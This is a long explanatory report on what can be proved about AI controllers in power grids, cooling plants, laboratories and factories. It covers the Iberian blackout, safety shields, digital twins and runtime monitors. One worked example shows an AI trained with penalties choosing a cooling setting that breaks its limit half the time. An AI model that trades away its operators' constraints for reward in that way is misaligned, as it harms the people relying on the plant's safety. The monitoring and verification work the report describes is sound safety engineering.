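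The two-level policy's good results come only from tests. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14% per run. On a larger grid, the plain policy also survived every run, with a peak loading of 88% compared with 87% for the full system, so the shield made almost no difference. The paper is also careless in places. It gives the larger grid 118 buses but only 59 transmission lines, which is hard to reconcile, and it still contains an instruction to insert the charts.

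A project at Oxford addresses the demand side of the grid, where millions of car chargers, heat pumps and batteries could shift their consumption to match supply. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a central dispatcher could not compute or communicate instructions for so many devices. The project instead uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to coordinate. It aims to produce a graded set of test problems, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and an extension of that platform to the gatekeeper workflow of ARIA's programme.

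The main output so far is GradMAP, a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. Accounting for a limit during training does not prove that the trained controllers respect it, as the figures of Giraud and colleagues show. PSAL Oxford lists no safety proof among the project's key outputs. A second output uses reinforcement learning to adjust the power draw of AI data centres to support the grid's frequency, and the project presents it as a demonstration of potential.

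### What operators let AI do in 2026

Grid companies' established use of machine learning is to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. A bad forecast can be expensive, but it affects the grid only through a conventional optimiser and a human operator. A fast neural dispatcher used for planning would also not control the grid directly. It could screen thousands of scenarios, and engineers could recalculate the important ones properly.

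An AI that advises operators is closer to the controls. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes the software that control rooms typically have. The software checks a list of possible failures every five, ten or fifteen minutes, or when an operator asks, and displays those that would violate a limit. People then decide what to do. The software simulates physics and needs no machine learning, but an adviser built with machine learning would fit the same role.

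In closed-loop control, the AI's output goes to the equipment without a person approving it. PSAL Oxford states that the lack of safety guarantees prevents system operators and the companies that pool flexible devices from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Malik also describes real-world deployment of learned controllers as limited. No operator appears to have let a learned controller dispatch a national grid.

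Grids contain plenty of closed-loop control, performed by simple devices. Voltage regulators on generators respond within a few hundred milliseconds. Relays disconnect equipment whose voltage or current is out of range. When frequency falls too far, automatic schemes cut off blocks of customers. Engineers can analyze each of these devices on its own, but the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 came from how they acted together.

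### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two operators unaffected by the blackout. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

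Alternating current carries active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment and is measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to be high when little power is flowing through the grid.

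From about noon, power swung back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports. Both measures worked, and both raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, trace what followed from the panel's report:

- 12:32:00 to 12:32:48. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Their reactive power was in fixed proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage, so the grid lost about 100 MVAr of absorption.
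- 12:32:57. A transformer near Granada disconnected. The plants behind it had been producing 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr.
- 12:33:16 and 12:33:17. Plants producing 727 MW and then 928 MW disconnected in several provinces.
- 12:33:19 to 12:33:21. Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

By 12:33:29 the blackout was complete, according to the trade site Digital Substation.

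Each plant that disconnected had been holding the voltage down, so its loss pushed its neighbours closer to their own disconnection thresholds. Albustami and Taha express this as a ratio. If plant j absorbs Qⱼ of reactive power, and losing each MVAr of that absorption raises the voltage at plant i by Sᵢⱼ, then losing plant j uses up a fraction SᵢⱼQⱼ/hᵢ of the margin hᵢ between plant i's voltage and its threshold. If the fraction reaches 1, plant i disconnects as well (after a delay, if its relay has one). For example, if Sᵢⱼ is 0.02 kV per MVAr, losing 165 MVAr of absorption raises the voltage at plant i by 3.3 kV. Plant i would stay connected if its margin were 10 kV, but with a margin of 3 kV it would disconnect, and the grid would lose its absorption too.

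### What the usual checks left out

Digital Substation reports that the grid was N-1 secure in all the operators' coordination calculations on the morning of the blackout. *The SO presents its report* (2025), published by Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish transmission grid, attributes the blackout to accumulated circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Red Eléctrica has a stake in this explanation, because the alternative is that its own checks were inadequate.

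Whether the events exceeded N-1 depends on whether the disconnections at Granada, Badajoz and elsewhere count as separate failures. If they were independent, the grid suffered three or more failures in 20 seconds, which no N-1 rule covers. But if high voltage after one disconnection caused the next, they were a single failure and its consequences, and an N-1 check with the right model should have simulated the whole sequence. The panel describes a cascade, which supports the second reading. It also found that voltage was already rising fast before the first large disconnection, while large renewable plants cut their output and small wind and solar units changed theirs or disconnected.

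The standard check, real-time contingency analysis, removes one element at a time and calculates the flows and transmission voltages once the grid has settled. Albustami and Taha explain why this could not reveal the danger. The relays that disconnected the plants often measured voltage on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high while the transmission voltage is acceptable. At Granada the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The transformers can adjust their ratio to correct this, but typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. Because the check covers only the settled state, it also doesn't show which controls act in time. The panel concluded that manual measures were too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only fast automatic voltage control could have helped. Other common methods look for overloaded lines or for voltage that is too low.

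Full dynamic simulation can reproduce such a cascade if it includes the relays, but it needs a separate run for every event and every state of the grid. EPRI adds that contingency tools typically simulate only physical faults, which would exclude a rapid drop in solar output. Operators also changed the grid faster than tools that run periodically could follow. In one ten-minute stretch they disconnected 17 shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power), connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, and it predates the panel's final report. Its general description of the tools is probably still sound. EPRI also says that nobody has documented which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

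Red Eléctrica says that its daily planning always assumed that generators would meet their obligations to control voltage, and that on the day of the blackout they did not absorb the required reactive power. The panel, which assigned no liability, found that some conventional generators had deviated from their reference values. The rule itself was also weak. Albustami and Taha report that a generator complied if 9 of 12 samples in an hour were correct, and that the rule set no response time. A model that assumes prompt voltage control from every compliant generator is therefore not a sound over-approximation, because the rules permit behaviour that the model excludes. EPRI also notes that one of two generators scheduled to support voltage in the south-west had dropped out the night before and was not replaced.

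Even the automatic defences, which worked largely as designed, could not stop the collapse. They cut off customers when frequency falls. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but the danger here was rising voltage, which lower demand could push up further.

The official scale for grading incidents has a similar gap in specification. According to the chapter of the panel's report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier swings didn't violate its criteria either. A verifier that used those thresholds as its specification could have approved the grid's behavior seconds before the blackout.

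### Is a grid a closed domain?

The physics behind all this was already known. Albustami and Taha built a screening method from the mechanisms in the panel's report and tested it on four benchmark grids and a simulated 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the Iberian cascade. It flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the time the relays take to act, and no plant it declared safe disconnected within that time. Where data on a relay is missing, the method assumes the worst value in a range, and if that leaves no margin, it does not certify the plant. The tests used simulations, so they do not prove that the method works on the real Spanish grid, but they suggest that engineers can add the missing mechanisms to a model.

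Getting the facts for such a model is harder. Private companies own the plants and choose the relay settings, and the panel found many settings that did not meet the requirements. Rooftop solar installations disconnected in large numbers, and the local network companies could not see their output in real time. Even after months of investigation, the panel could not determine why some plants disconnected because of gaps in the data, pv magazine reports. In the terms used for the water tank, the grid has fairly good physical closure but poor informational closure, because the operator has no measurements of much of what matters to safety.

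A gatekeeper whose model accounted for what was unknown would have had to assume the worst in each of these places. It would probably have refused to certify the plan for 28 April, and quite possibly the plans for many other sunny days that passed without incident. EPRI notes that on 22 April, voltage in the south-west jumped by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV at some points. Refusing would have been correct, but it would have meant paying more power stations to run for voltage control, a cost similar in kind to the £1,200 an hour on the three-bus grid.

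The cheaper remedy in the long run is to change the grid so that a simpler model describes it accurately. The panel recommends steps in this direction, which include making renewable plants respond to voltage, limiting 400 kV grids to a range of 380–420 kV across Europe, correcting the relay settings and letting operators monitor small generators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the technology for the solutions as ready to deploy. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

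Neither of the AI controllers described above would have helped in its present form. The networks of Giraud and colleagues work with steady states and ignore relays. Malik's shield checks only whether lines are overloaded, and on 28 April lightly loaded lines were part of the problem, so it would probably not have intervened. A dispatcher that acts every few minutes would have been too slow to respond in the 32 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the blackout. Its chance to prevent the collapse came earlier, in the choice of how many voltage-controlling generators would be running at noon. A proof about its choices would have to cover the relays, the ramps and the speed of every device expected to respond.

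## What can be guaranteed in AI-run cooling plants, laboratories and factories?

The Spanish grid was hard to model largely because many companies owned parts of it, and the operator could not predict what their equipment would do. A cooling plant, laboratory or factory usually has one owner, who can choose the machines, install sensors and control who enters. This makes guarantees easier to get for some hazards. The table compares the three domains.

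| Domain | What the AI controls | Hazards that engineers can write as limits | What enforces the limits | What stays outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling plant | Equipment settings | Settings and temperatures out of range | The plant's local control system | Equipment faults, unexpected heat |
| Laboratory | The choice of experiments, sometimes the robots | Overfilling, overheating, collisions, known incompatible reagents | A check before each action and a fast controller during it | Unknown reaction products, mislabelled materials |
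| Factory | Robot arms and hands | Machines moving when people are close | A separate safety controller | Whether the robot does the job correctly |

### Cooling plants

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators learned from the advice but found it too laborious to carry out by hand, so Google later let the AI change the settings itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program then chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while satisfying constraints written by the operators.

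The data centre's local control system checked each of the AI's instructions against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the conventional control rules at any time. The AI also discarded actions in which it had low confidence, but this gives the least assurance of these safeguards because the AI calculated the confidence itself.

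The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed. Even within that range, the AI found methods that surprised the operators, such as using winter weather to make colder water than usual. The local check didn't require anyone to foresee these methods, just as the tank proof didn't depend on how the AI chose the inflow.

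A local check can guarantee that every setting is in range, but Gamble and Gao offer no proof that the servers stay cool. The temperature also depends on how much heat the servers produce and whether the pumps and fans work.

Engineers can train an AI to respect a limit by penalising violations, or they can make violations impossible. Suppose the air reaching the servers must not exceed 27 °C, and its temperature is always either one degree above or one degree below the setting, with equal probability. Raising the setting by one degree saves £4 an hour. In training, the AI is penalised £7 an hour for every degree over the limit. Between settings of 26 and 28 °C, the air is too warm half the time, so each extra degree saves £4 an hour but adds only £3.50 in expected penalties. A perfectly trained AI therefore chooses 28 °C, which puts the air at 29 °C half the time. With a penalty of £10,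 the best setting is 26 °C, which keeps the air within the limit, but a network that has learned this only approximately may still exceed it.

Engineers can rule out forbidden settings by making the network's last step compute 18 + 8σ(z), where z is the number the rest of the network produces and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature setting then stays between 18 and 26 °C regardless of what the AI has learned, and the air stays at or below 27 °C as long as it is within one degree of the setting. If a fan fails and the difference grows to five degrees, the air can reach 31 °C without the AI ever issuing a forbidden command.

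*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and cooling control, draws the same distinction. Clamping the output or projecting it onto the permitted range gives a hard guarantee at each decision, while penalties do not. Some of the review's evidence on constraints comes from power-system benchmarks, which are a weak guide to how often buildings would break their limits.

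The review also shows that learned controllers seldom replace conventional ones. A learner can tune an existing controller, choose the temperatures that the controller aims for, work alongside an optimiser, or operate the equipment directly. Even in the last case, a simple control layer usually remains underneath. In one energy-storage system, that layer altered any action that would have broken the storage limits. This left the AI unable to learn which of its actions were impossible, so the designers added penalties to its reward. The penalties improved the learning, and the layer still enforced the limits.

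Google's result did not lead quickly to widespread use in other buildings. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find few studies that test learned controllers at full scale in real buildings with commercial equipment. Reported savings range from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy costs, but the studies use different baselines, and some are simulations.

### Laboratories

A cloud laboratory is a remote facility where robots carry out experiments that people or AI systems order over a network. The order may be an ordinary sentence, which software has to turn into a protocol and then into robot movements. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) present an AI agent that writes the protocol. Software validates the agent's draft, and the agent corrects any errors. In three simulated laboratories, it produced a correct protocol on the first attempt 97% of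 the time.

A correctly written protocol can still cause an explosion. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for AI-run laboratories, therefore puts a series of checks between the request and the robot. For the request "transfer 10 µL from vessel A to vessel B", the checks would work roughly as follows.

1. The AI submits the request, and the software logs it together with the AI's reasoning.
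2. The software reserves the pipette and both vessels, so that no other process can use them, and records the current sensor readings.
3. A digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory kept up to date with measurements, simulates the whole operation. The final state alone is not enough, because the pipette might hit something on the way.
4. A checker compares the simulated states with the laboratory's limits and rejects the request if any state breaks one.
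5. The pipette moves along two horizontal axes to vessel A, descends, draws the liquid and retraces its path in reverse order. It then makes the same movements at vessel B. Each movement needs a speed, an acceleration and a position limit, none of which appeared in the original sentence.
6. Sensors confirm that the transfer happened. If it didn't, the software stops and logs the failure.

Each limit in step 4 is a function of the laboratory's state, c, whose value must not be positive. For a 50 mL vessel, c is the volume of liquid in mL minus 50. If the vessel holds 42 mL and the AI asks to add 10 mL, c would be 2, so the checker refuses. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes similar limits on clearances between moving parts, stirring speeds and combinations of chemicals. The volume check depends on an accurate inventory, and the recorded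 42 mL is wrong if an earlier transfer failed without anyone noticing.

Temperature must be controlled during the experiment as well as checked beforehand. *Safe-SDL* uses a control barrier function, which restricts how fast a quantity can approach its limit. For a vessel with a limit of 80 °C, the rule might be that the temperature can rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining margin, h. That allows one degree a minute at 70 °C and a tenth of a degree at 79 °C. The rate of change of h is then at least −0.1h, so after t minutes the margin is at least h(0)e^(−0.1t), which never reaches zero. The controller changes the AI's heating command only as much as the rule requires.

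The rule works only while some available command satisfies it. Suppose a reaction warms the vessel by 2 degrees a minute, and full cooling removes only 1.5. The temperature then rises by at least half a degree a minute whatever the controller does. Above 75 °C the rule allows less than that, so no command satisfies it. The check before the experiment has to rule out such reactions.

*Safe-SDL* gives the example of an AI that proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the checker rejected the plan. The AI then proposed adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the checker accepted.

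The guarantee such a check can give depends on what chemists know about the reaction. Suppose a reagent releases 180 kJ as it reacts, and warming the vessel's contents by one degree takes 2 kJ. If the reagent is added all at once, it could warm them by 90 degrees before the cooler had much effect. Adding it evenly over 30 minutes releases heat at 100 W, which a 150 W cooler can remove. But this assumes that each drop reacts as soon as it enters the vessel. If the reaction starts late, the reagent builds up and then releases its heat all at once.

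A cruder limit avoids that assumption. If the contents start at 25 °C and are safe up to 80 °C, the laboratory can allow only enough reagent to release 110 kJ. The vessel then stays within its limit even if the cooler fails and all the reagent reacts at once. *Safe-SDL* recommends the same principle for high-temperature materials work, where accidents can develop too quickly for people to react. This guarantee requires only an upper bound on the heat released, but the batch has to be smaller. For a new reaction, even that bound may be unknown, and the laboratory has to assume a pessimistic one until experiments provide a better estimate.

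Unknown products are harder to guard against. A table of incompatible chemicals covers known combinations, but 1,000 reagents make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, most of which nobody will have tested. After the first reaction, the vessel may also contain something that isn't in the table. *Safe-SDL* describes a case where an AI-directed synthesis made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it could not tell the two apart, and the system carried on with the next steps and produced a complex mixture. Nobody was hurt, but each later safety check would have used a false description of what was in the vessel. The laboratory added a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass.

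*Safe-SDL* also lists robot collisions, mix-ups of materials and overheating under conditions an AI had recommended. It attributes such incidents mostly to missing limits, inadequate sensors and poor checking of the AI's procedures. Stronger proofs would not have helped much with missing limits or inadequate sensors.

In practice, laboratories also achieve safety by limiting what the AI does. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) reports a campaign on one reaction system in which an agent ordered measurements, analysed the results, flagged failed transfers and ranked the reaction conditions. Humans designed and prepared the plate of reactions, approved the limits of the campaign and enabled the agent to run. The agent made no chemicals, so it could not mix the wrong reagents, though it could waste instrument time. The next planned step is to let the agent choose each new condition while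 an operator or approved automation prepares the sample.

That caution seems reasonable, because *LABSHIELD*, a benchmark from March 2026, found significant deficiencies in how AI models interpreted complex laboratory risks. Newer models may well do better, but the volume limit holds however well they perform.

### Factories

Most factory machines run on programmable logic controllers. These are small, rugged computers that repeat a short cycle, often many times a second: read the sensors, run the program, set the motors and valves. The programs are often simple enough to verify. Suppose an AI can ask a motor to start, and the controller computes

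motor = (start or motor already running) and guard closed and not stop.

If the guard is open, "guard closed" is false, so the whole expression is false and the program switches the motor off. This holds for all eight combinations of the other three values, and the AI controls only one of those three values.

For longer programs, engineers use a model checker, a tool that explores every state the program can reach. *Safe-SDL* cites Safe-ROS, a robot architecture whose designers used this method to verify rules such as "the robot must stop within a set time after detecting a nearby obstacle." The number of states grows quickly with the size of the program, so engineers keep the safety logic small and verify only that. In Safe-ROS and similar systems, the verified parts are typically a small fraction of the code, and engineers rely on ordinary testing for much of the rest, including the sensor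 drivers.

A proof about the program also says nothing about the wiring. If the switch that feeds the motor has welded shut, the motor keeps running after the program has turned it off. For dangerous machines, factories therefore add a separate safety controller with its own sensors and its own means of cutting the power, often duplicated so that one failed part cannot prevent a stop. The AI can command any movement it likes, but the machine moves only while the safety controller permits it. (The guarantee fails if an attacker can reprogram that controller.)

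Engineers can calculate whether a robot will stop before a person reaches it. Suppose the robot stops when someone crosses a light beam, and nobody walks towards it faster than 1.6 metres a second. The beam and the controller take 0.05 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. A person covers at most 1.6 × 0.35 = 0.56 metres in that time, so a beam 0.6 metres beyond the robot's reach is far enough away. The guarantee depends on somebody testing the brakes, because if they wear and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop, the person could cover 0.88 metres and reach it while it is still moving.

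Stopping also has to be safe. A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually lock its joints, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody. It needs to sit down or steady itself before its power is cut, so the guarantee depends on its motors and balance software.

A safety controller can prevent a robot from hitting someone, but it can't make the robot do its job. Manufacturers report success rates to show how often robots complete their tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. According to *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026), humanoid robots running the model sorted loose metal brackets into containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, and succeeded 96% of the time. The project is a proof of concept. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini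 Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) says DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted or how many attempts the robots made.

A success rate is more precise when it is measured over more attempts. One failure in 25 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate between 0.1% and 20%. With 100 failures in 2,500 attempts, the range is 3.3% to 4.8%. Even a success rate known to be exactly 96% may be too low for unattended work. If that rate applies to each bracket, a container needs ten brackets and errors are independent, about a third of the containers will have at least one error.

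The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a different trial in more detail. A wheeled robot moved containers for just over eight hours, at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90%, so it may have failed almost 50 times. Most such failures are probably harmless, and better models will make them rarer. But these rates were measured under particular conditions, whereas the light-beam calculation holds for every command the AI could give, as long as its assumptions are true.

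Gasgoo also reports that DeepMind's new model behaves more safely around people and obstacles. This is useful, but the behaviour is learned, so it is no more a guarantee than the success rates are. A factory would still need the safety controller.

### Why the guarantees stop at physical limits

In practice, the guarantees are limits on a few physical quantities, such as a setting, a volume, a temperature or the distance between a person and a moving arm. Each guarantee depends on assumptions about the equipment. None of the three domains has a proof that the AI will complete its whole task correctly.

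Humanoid robots are useful in factories because they can work with loose parts in an ordinary bin, but this also makes their work hard to prove correct. That is partly because engineers can write "at most 50 mL" as a formula, but nobody has a comparable formula that tells from a camera image whether a robot has picked the right bracket from a heap. Engineers could remove this problem by having a machine deliver the brackets one at a time, always in the same position. A short program could then move them, and a model checker could verify the program, but the factory would hardly need a capable AI for that job.

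## Can a digital twin be the model that a proof relies on?

In the laboratory design *Safe-SDL*, software tests each operation on a digital twin before a robot carries it out. If the twin predicts that a vessel will peak at 70 °C and the real vessel reaches 90 °C, the check has failed, even if the software made no calculation errors.

The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, updates with data from the real system, can make predictions, and informs decisions. Information must flow both ways between the real system and its virtual representation, so a simulation alone does not qualify. The physical side is the plant and its sensors, and the virtual side is one or more models, their parameters (such as a fan's efficiency) and their current state (such as the temperature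 in each room).

In a cooling plant, a sensor might read 24.6 °C where the twin had predicted 24.1 °C. Software corrects the twin's state and, if such differences persist, its parameters, perhaps by lowering a fan's estimated efficiency. It then simulates several possible settings and either applies the best one or shows it to an operator. The plant responds, the sensors record the result, and the updating cycle starts again.

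### A good predictor without a bound

Engineers often judge a twin by its average error. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin built for a working research reactor at Purdue University. It combines detailed physical models with faster approximations that keep up with the reactor's one-second cycle. The twin ran alongside the reactor while operators twice raised the power from zero to 10%, then to 65%, and brought it back to zero. Predicted and measured power differed by 9.2% on average.

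That may be good enough to help an operator, but it is of little use in a proof. If the twin predicts 65% power, an average-sized error could put the real figure at 71%, and nobody has established how large the error could get. An average also doesn't show where the errors are. One neural network in the twin estimates the flow of neutrons throughout the core. It differed from the detailed simulation by 3.62% on average, but by up to 70% in places, mainly near the control rods, the neutron source and the edges, where the flow is small and the percentages are therefore inflated. Compared with measurements from gold foils placed in the reactor, its average error was 17.81%.

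Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) note in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that modellers usually fit a model by minimising its average error, which puts no limit on how far the real system can stray from it. A digital twin fitted this way predicts what the plant is likely to do, but verification requires a sound over-approximation, whose predictions can be imprecise as long as they always include what the plant actually does.

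Some tests of AI controllers don't show what happens when a digital twin is wrong. In the benchmark *OperAItor* (2026), for example, AI agents deal with faults in a simulated chemical plant, and the twin is an exact copy of that plant.

### Adding the error to the model

The most direct repair is to bound the twin's error and treat it as a disturbance. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) gives the formula for a linear model. The real plant follows x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where x is the current state, u the command, w the outside disturbance and x′ the next state. Engineers have only estimates Ā and B̄. They can still describe the plant exactly as x′ = Āx + B̄u + w̄, provided that

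w̄ = (A − Ā)x + (B − B̄)u + w.

The term w̄ represents all of the model's error. If engineers know a set that always contains w̄, a verifier can check the controller against every value in that set.

In the water tank, the pump adds at most 0.3 m a minute and the open drain removes 0.5 m. Suppose the real pump delivers up to 5% more than the AI commands, and rain adds up to 0.02 m a minute. The total error is then at most 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.035 m a minute. The original proof still works, but the peak rises from 9.8 m to 9.835 m.

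Finding the bound is harder when the error depends on the state. The term (A − Ā)x grows with x, so engineers can bound it only if x stays within some range, which is usually what they were trying to prove. An induction can avoid this circularity because each step needs the bound only for states that the previous steps have shown to be safe. In the 2025 study, the controller may occasionally break its limits, so there is no such range, and the bound comes from samples.

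*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a finite number of samples to bound the gap over a whole range of states, including unsampled ones. This requires a limit on how quickly the gap can change. For example, engineers might measure the gap every 2 degrees between 20 and 80 °C and never find one larger than 0.5 degrees. If they also know that the gap changes by at most 0.1 degrees for each degree of temperature, it is at most 0.6 degrees everywhere in that range, because every temperature is within one degree of a measured one. A valve that sticks only between 40.5 and 41.5 °C could break that assumption without affecting any measurement. The paper's data also come from a detailed simulator instead of a real machine, so the gap between that simulator and the machine still has to be bounded.

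The bound may hold only with some probability. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) adds up the chances of error for all the quantities in the model. With ten quantities and a 0.1% chance of error in each bound, there is up to a 1% chance that at least one bound is wrong.

### Testing the model against recordings

Engineers can also test whether the sets a model predicts contain the plant's measured behavior. Reachset conformance, one of three standards that Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff distinguish, requires each measurement to lie within the set predicted for that moment. If the plant conforms, a claim proved for the model, such as "the vessel never exceeds 80 °C", also holds for the plant, because the plant cannot do anything the model rules out.

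Checking each moment separately is not enough for claims about sequences. For example, a model may assume that a thermometer always reads one degree too high or always reads one degree too low. Both errors are possible at any moment, so a recording from the plant in which the error goes from −1 to +1 passes the test, although the model cannot produce it. A proof that the error never jumps by two degrees would then hold for the model even though the plant violates it. Trace conformance rules this out by requiring the model to reproduce the whole sequence. Simulation conformance also requires the internal states to match, which engineers can test only if they can measure those states.

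In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tried the first standard on real hardware, a car brake on a test bench. In each of eight tests, they braked once from 100 km/h and recorded pressure and torque 100 times over 1.5 seconds. The temperature varied between tests, and in some the brake was wet or rusty. A conventional model fitted jointly to six of the tests had a mean squared pressure error more than seven times that of any model fitted to one test alone.

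They then added six uncertain quantities to the joint model and calculated ranges for them that kept the predicted sets small but still large enough to enclose every measurement from those six tests. The resulting sets also enclosed the measurements from the two tests they had held back.

Their theorem puts a number on this success. Suppose n tests determine p parameters, and a new test is statistically interchangeable with the old ones. The expected probability that the model encloses the new test is then at least

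1 − p/(n + 1).

With six parameters and six tests, the guarantee is 1/7, or about 14%. A guarantee of 99% would take 599 tests, and one of 99.99% would take 59,999. Lützow and colleagues say a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests and more varied commands, since all eight tests used the same command. The brake study's method can produce bounds, but it has been tried only on a bench, with too little data for a strong guarantee. The Purdue team has a twin of an operating facility but no bound for it.

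### What a thousand comparisons can prove

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. In its simplest form, engineers record N errors and use the largest as the bound. They assume that the recorded errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning equally likely to occur in any order. The new error then exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/(N + 1). To get this down to one in 10,000, engineers need 9,999 recordings. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) gives the same minimum as (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

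That probability is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineers might have collected. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) notes that actual coverage varies between sets, so a stronger claim needs a separate confidence level.

Suppose engineers choose an error bound in advance, compare the twin with the plant in 1,000 independent steps, and never see a larger error. If larger errors occur in a fraction p of steps, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that larger errors occur in at most about 0.3% of steps. For a controller that acts every second, or 86,400 times a day, that limit still allows about 259 such errors a day. To lower it to one in 10,000 days, the engineers would need about 2.6 billion comparisons without a larger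 error, which would take 82 years at one comparison a second.

Even this assumes that the samples are independent. A thousand consecutive seconds last less than 17 minutes, so they may all come from one calm afternoon. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for this kind of data. In its experiments, coverage was too low at first and reached the intended level only after about 1,000 samples, or ten seconds.

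A new AI controller causes a more serious problem, because it may take the plant into states that the old controller avoided. If it searches for the cheapest settings, it will tend to find those where the twin wrongly predicts a saving. *LC-Opt* (2025) uses a twin that its developers checked against the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer. They plan to try the AI on a small physical test bed and then run it in "shadow mode" in a data centre, where it computes commands from live measurements but does not control anything. Shadow mode is a safe way to find mistakes, but it would only record states that occur under the existing controller.

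The rest of the assurance has to come from physical laws and engineered limits. Suppose a tank holds 1,000 kg of water and its heater can deliver at most 10 kW. Warming the water by 1°C takes about 4.2 MJ, so the temperature can rise by at most about 0.14°C a minute. This limit follows from conservation of energy and three facts that an inspector can check: the amount of water, the heater's maximum power and the absence of any other source of heat, which is the hardest to check. No realistic number of comparisons could establish the limit for every minute of the next ten years. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) draws the same distinction for robot arms. A disturbance bound known in advance gives an absolute guarantee, while one estimated from data gives only a probabilistic one.

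Within such limits, the twin can still help the AI save energy by predicting how fast the water will actually warm, but the proof relies only on the figure of 0.14 degrees.

### Monitoring the model at run time

Inspected limits can fail too, so engineers add a runtime monitor. *ModelPlex*, a method described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), derives the monitor from the verified model and proves the monitor correct. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) explains that the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the new measurement from the previous one. If not, a backup controller takes over.

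A single surprising measurement is weaker evidence against a model that predicts only probabilities. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that score each prediction against what happens next and keep a running average with a margin of error. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the real system. In the paper's experiments, a monitor that compares two models could often tell which was better after a few hundred observations. But the average covers only past predictions, and thousands of good ones can hide one dangerous error. Another version lets engineers give more weight to critical events, such as the system leaving a region that the model treats as inescapable.

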